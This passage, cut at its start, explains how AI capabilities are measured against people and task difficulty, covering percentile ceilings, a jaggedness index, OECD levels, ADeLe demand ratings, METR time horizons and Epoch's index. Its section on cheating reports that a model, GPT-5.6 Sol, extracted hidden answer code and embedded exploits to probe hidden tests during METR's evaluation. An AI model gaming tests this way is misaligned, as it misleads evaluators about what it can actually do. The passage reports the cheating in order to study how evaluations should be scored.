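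or about the 99.4th percentile. The limit of 3 therefore never affects a good score on this test, because the questions run out first. A system that solved all 15 easily would get the same result as one that only just managed. In Levels of AGI, such a system could reach the Exceptional tier, and it would have to get every question right in a single sitting to do so, since the 99th percentile is at about 14.4 points. No score could show that it was Superhuman.

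The ceiling on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is much lower. With $\mu = 64.2$ and $\sigma = 22.8$, a perfect score of 100 percent has a $z$ of only 1.57, or about the 94th percentile, so no system could rank above Expert. The bell curve is also a poor fit, because it implies that about 6 percent of people score more than 100 percent. Counting the people who got every puzzle right would give a more accurate percentile than the formula, but it wouldn't make the test harder.

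These ceilings also affect the jaggedness index, which Morris, Altman and colleagues propose as a single number for how uneven a system's abilities are. It is the standard deviation of the system's own $z$ scores across $N$ tests:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is their average. With two tests, $J$ is simply half the difference between the two scores. The index is zero for a system that is equally far above or below the human average on everything, so it doesn't measure how capable the system is. A low index can belong to a system that is bad at everything.

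Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly two standard deviations above the human average on the mathematics and about one below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's index is 0.91. Morris, Altman and colleagues take the drop as an example of a model becoming smoother, because the newer model improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

Most of that drop would have happened however well Gemini 3 Pro did on the mathematics. Its $z$ on the puzzles rose by about 1.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks on the AIME that Gemini 3 Pro could gain at most 0.5 there. Even with a perfect 15, Gemini 3 Pro's index would have been only 1.01. A system with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47. The index describes unevenness fairly only if every test leaves the system room to improve.

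The index also needs a human value for comparison. Morris, Altman and colleagues compare a model with the average of many people because individual people are uneven too. But an average is more even than almost anyone in the group. If people's scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, a typical person has an index of about 0.34, about 7 percent of people have an index of at least 0.91, and fewer than 1 in 300 reach 1.50. On these assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more uneven than nearly anyone, while Gemini 3 Pro was about as uneven as some people. The two tests had different groups of human participants, so nobody can check the assumed correlation from these data.

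## Scales based on task difficulty instead of human rank

Scores on DeepMind's ten faculties and the jaggedness index both depend on a sample of people, and good samples are hard to get. A tester can instead measure how difficult tasks are and report the hardest ones a system can handle. Like a criterion-referenced score, this result shouldn't change when people get better or worse at the tasks. But people help set all of the scales below.

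### Levels that experts describe

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes AI Capability Indicators for nine domains, from language and vision to handling objects. Experts wrote descriptions of five levels for each domain. Creativity is probably the most open-ended domain.

| Level | What the system's work must be like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a useful imitation of human work | replace an ingredient in a recipe |
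| 2 | valuable and novel | write a story that blends genres |
| 3 | valuable, novel and surprising | win a video game with an unexpected strategy |
| 4 | suited to a changing context, at the level of "the general population" | write a wedding speech |
| 5 | transformative, "on par with those of world‑class human creators" | write a bestselling autobiography that critics admire |

To apply level 4, a rater has to decide whether a wedding speech is "humorous, personal yet appropriate", as the full description requires, and readers often disagree about such things. The rater doesn't have to estimate what share of people could have written a better speech. But the top two levels bring back a comparison with people, first with the general population and then with the best creators.

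These two levels are also partly process-based. Level 5 requires a system to have its own goals and decide for itself what to create. A system that wrote a bestseller because a publisher asked for one would not qualify, however good the book was. The levels also may not be in order of difficulty. One level 3 example, an installation that combines visual art, music and interactive elements, sounds harder than a wedding speech.

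The OECD's experts decide which level current systems have reached. They had no comprehensive benchmark for creativity, so they relied on examples. They credit recent generative models and the game-playing program AlphaZero with surprising work, which fits the description of level 3. But they write that most generative systems "struggle to produce surprising outputs". Both could be true if only a few systems surprise people, or if most do so only rarely. The scale has no rule for how often a system must meet a level's description to be rated at that level.

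In the other domains, the experts rated the most advanced language models at roughly level 3 for language, GPT-4 at level 2 or 3 for metacognition, and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction. Sony's social robot AIBO is also at level 2 there, but for different reasons. AIBO has a body and a basic identity, while ChatGPT is better at solving social problems. Giving both the same level hides this difference, just as a single percentile for memory can hide a poor memory for events.

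The ADeLe Team, which develops a rival measure, dates these scales to June 2025, so the placements are of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. The team mainly objects that experts assign the levels instead of deriving them from test results. This objection is fair for creativity, but the experts had more evidence for vision. They examined 120 applications of computer vision and surveyed computer scientists, though they also asked ChatGPT 4o for its opinion.

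### Rating the questions

The rival measure is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). It rates what each test question demands on 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a description and three sample questions for every level.

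GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and their ratings agreed well with one another and with GPT-4o's.

The researchers then estimate a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, in four steps:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the mathematics in it.
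2. Run the model on these questions.
3. Calculate the share it gets right at each level.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to these shares, and find the level at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

If $a$ is the ability and $k$ is the steepness of the curve, the probability of success at level $\ell$ is

$$p(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\ell - a)}}$$

which is one half when $\ell = a$. The preprint that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) released under the same title works this out for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The first step leaves 3,785 questions, most of them at level 4, and the model's ability comes out at 4.3.

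With a score of 4.3, the model would still miss some easier questions and answer some harder ones. If $k = 2$, a value chosen here because it roughly reproduces the model's overall accuracy of 62 percent, the model would answer about 93 percent of the questions at level 3, 65 percent at level 4 and 20 percent at level 5.

If someone added thousands of level-5 questions to the test, the model's accuracy would drop below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3. This makes the ability score more useful than a percentage, which depends on the mix of questions. The ability score also explains why one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K but 13.3 percent on the hard half of OlymMATH, though both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning is 4.5, and a typical GSM8K question is at level 2 on that scale.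 The hard OlymMATH questions are around levels 4 and 5 on some scales.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a small program on the ratings and the model's results, then tested its predictions on tasks it hadn't seen. They report a score of 0.81 on a measure called AUROC. This means that, given one question the language model got right and one it got wrong, the program assigns the first a higher chance of success 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

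A language model trained on the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new ones. The ratings' advantage on new tasks is therefore small, though it was larger on new benchmarks. A person can also read the ratings and see why a question is likely to be difficult.

The scales have no upper limit in principle, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Some of the models they tested already had abilities above 5, which they could only estimate by extending the curve past the last level with questions. This problem is likely to get worse with newer models.

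### How many people could answer?

The levels are not independent of human rank, though they appear to be. To make level 4 in logical reasoning comparable with level 4 in chemistry, the researchers chose to base the levels on how many people can do the tasks.

For knowledge, they took the five levels to correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They noticed that about one person in $10^{\ell-1}$ could answer a question at level $\ell$, and adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. In its more exact form, a question is at level $\ell$ if a random group of $10^{\ell}$ people has at least a 95 percent chance of including someone who can answer it, and smaller groups on the scale don't. (The paper asks for the highest such level, but larger groups always do better, so it must mean the lowest.)

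If a share $q$ of people can answer the question, the chance that a group of $n$ includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

which reaches 95 percent when $q$ is about $3/n$. A level-4 question is therefore one that at least 3 in 10,000 people can answer, but fewer than 3 in 1,000. In other words, it's too hard for more than 99.7 percent of people. That is a norm-referenced statement, even though GPT-4o applies the scale by comparing questions with written descriptions.

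Romero and colleagues tried to check the rule of thumb against human results. They collected questions that people had answered in school surveys and reasoning tests. They gave language models each question, a description of the test takers and the share who answered correctly, then asked what share of the world's population would answer correctly.

The researchers couldn't test the whole world, so they checked the method by having the models estimate a full sample's results from those of one group within it, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international survey of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the group's own unadjusted results, so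 by this measure using a language model was worse than making no adjustment. Estimating the results of all humanity from those of one country's pupils is a much bigger step than either check involved, and nobody knows the right answer.

With that caution, the estimates suggest that the levels aren't evenly spaced. By the rule of thumb, each extra level divides the number of people who succeed by 10. Romero and colleagues estimated that it divides the number by about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for the length of the task. For comprehension, they estimated about 1, meaning that questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. If these figures are right, about a 26th of the people who succeed at one knowledge level would succeed two levels up, instead of a hundredth. A model that scored 4 in both knowledge and attention also wouldn't necessarily compare equally well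 with people on both.

The attempt doesn't place narrower groups, such as accountants or nurses, on the scales, so an employer can't use it to judge whether a model is as good as the workers it might replace.

### Hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

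If $h$ is the horizon, the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Suppose for simplicity that $\beta = 1$. The model would then complete about 83 percent of 10-minute tasks and 17 percent of tasks that take a person a little over four hours.

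A 50-minute horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people 50 minutes, however long the model itself takes. An employer therefore can't safely give it 50-minute jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which in this example would be only 12.5 minutes.

The time horizon isn't a rank, because it doesn't depend on how many people the model outperforms, but it does depend on which people METR timed. If those experts had been new to the software and had taken twice as long on every task, every horizon would have doubled without any change in the models. Romero and colleagues think scales based on human time make comparisons more meaningful, but they point out that METR's sample of people is very specific.

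ADeLe has a similar scale, "volume", based on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs for a task. The ADeLe team says that volume predicts success well, but that a single dimension explains much less than all the dimensions together.

### What counts as cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
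|---|---|---|
| as a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as a success | over 270 hours | |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

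The scoring rule makes so much difference partly because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and we know only a model's success rate on 16-hour tasks. A rate of 40 percent implies a horizon of about 11 hours. If the model cheats on another 40 percent of the attempts and we count those as successes, the horizon rises to 64 hours.

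METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

METR wants to know whether a model can do long projects. Most clients' files don't contain the finished product, so a success that depends on finding the answer there tells us little about what the model could do for them. The rule against cheating therefore makes sense even if only results matter, for the same reason as the rule against training on test questions. The rule can also be treated as part of the task, since writing a program without looking at the tests is a different task from getting it to pass them. The instructions must then state the restriction clearly, and METR suspects that their exact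 wording affects how often models cheat.

Still, counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids this problem, but for Sol it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The best remedy would be to fix the bugs and run those tasks again.

### Human groups as test-takers

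Another approach jointly estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for AI models, combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A 2026 extension replaces that number with scores for four abilities, called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It also treats groups of people as if they were models, with tiers that include the average human, the skilled generalist, the domain expert and the committee of experts.

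However, these groups have rarely taken the same tests. Researchers mostly give visual puzzles to ordinary people and hard science questions to experts. Scores exist for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities.

The extension therefore fixes part of the human order in advance, requiring a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. It also assumes that new models tend to improve on their predecessors, though scores can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four abilities, but four of them still placed the human tiers differently on agentic capabilities.

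The model calculates how far experts are above generalists, but the order of the two groups is built in. A chemist could well be worse at visual puzzles than a clever generalist, and the model's results couldn't show this. The same problem affects its conclusion that the best systems have probably passed average people but not experts on fluid intelligence.

The ADeLe Team objects more generally to estimating abilities from a whole pool of models, because adding new models or benchmarks can change the scores of old ones. ADeLe avoids this by using one model's results at a time, with ratings fixed in advance.

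### Difficulty without a pass mark

The difficulty of writing a letter of advice is easier to measure than the letter's success. METR could time advisers as they write one, and GPT-4o could rate how much verbal expression and knowledge of law the task requires. But both methods also depend on how often a system succeeds, so someone has to mark each letter as a pass or a fail.

The tests behind both measures mostly avoid this problem. METR uses software tasks, where a program can often check the result. ADeLe's questions come mainly from benchmarks with right answers, and few make high demands on verbal expression. Zhou and colleagues used language models to grade the answers and found good agreement with human graders, but they expect that more open-ended tasks may need better automated grading.

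A system could pass a project if a client would accept its work, as in the Remote Labor Index. A tester could then look for the project length at which clients accept half of the system's work. However, this only makes sense if the system does worse on longer projects, and newer models didn't on that benchmark. A curve of acceptance rate against project length would therefore be nearly flat. It might never cross 50 percent, or a slight change in the results could move the crossing point from hours to months.

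The OECD's descriptions cover far more open-ended work, including speeches and autobiographies, because they don't require counting successes. For the same reason, two experts could read the same ten wedding speeches, agree that six were good, and still disagree about whether the system had reached level 4.
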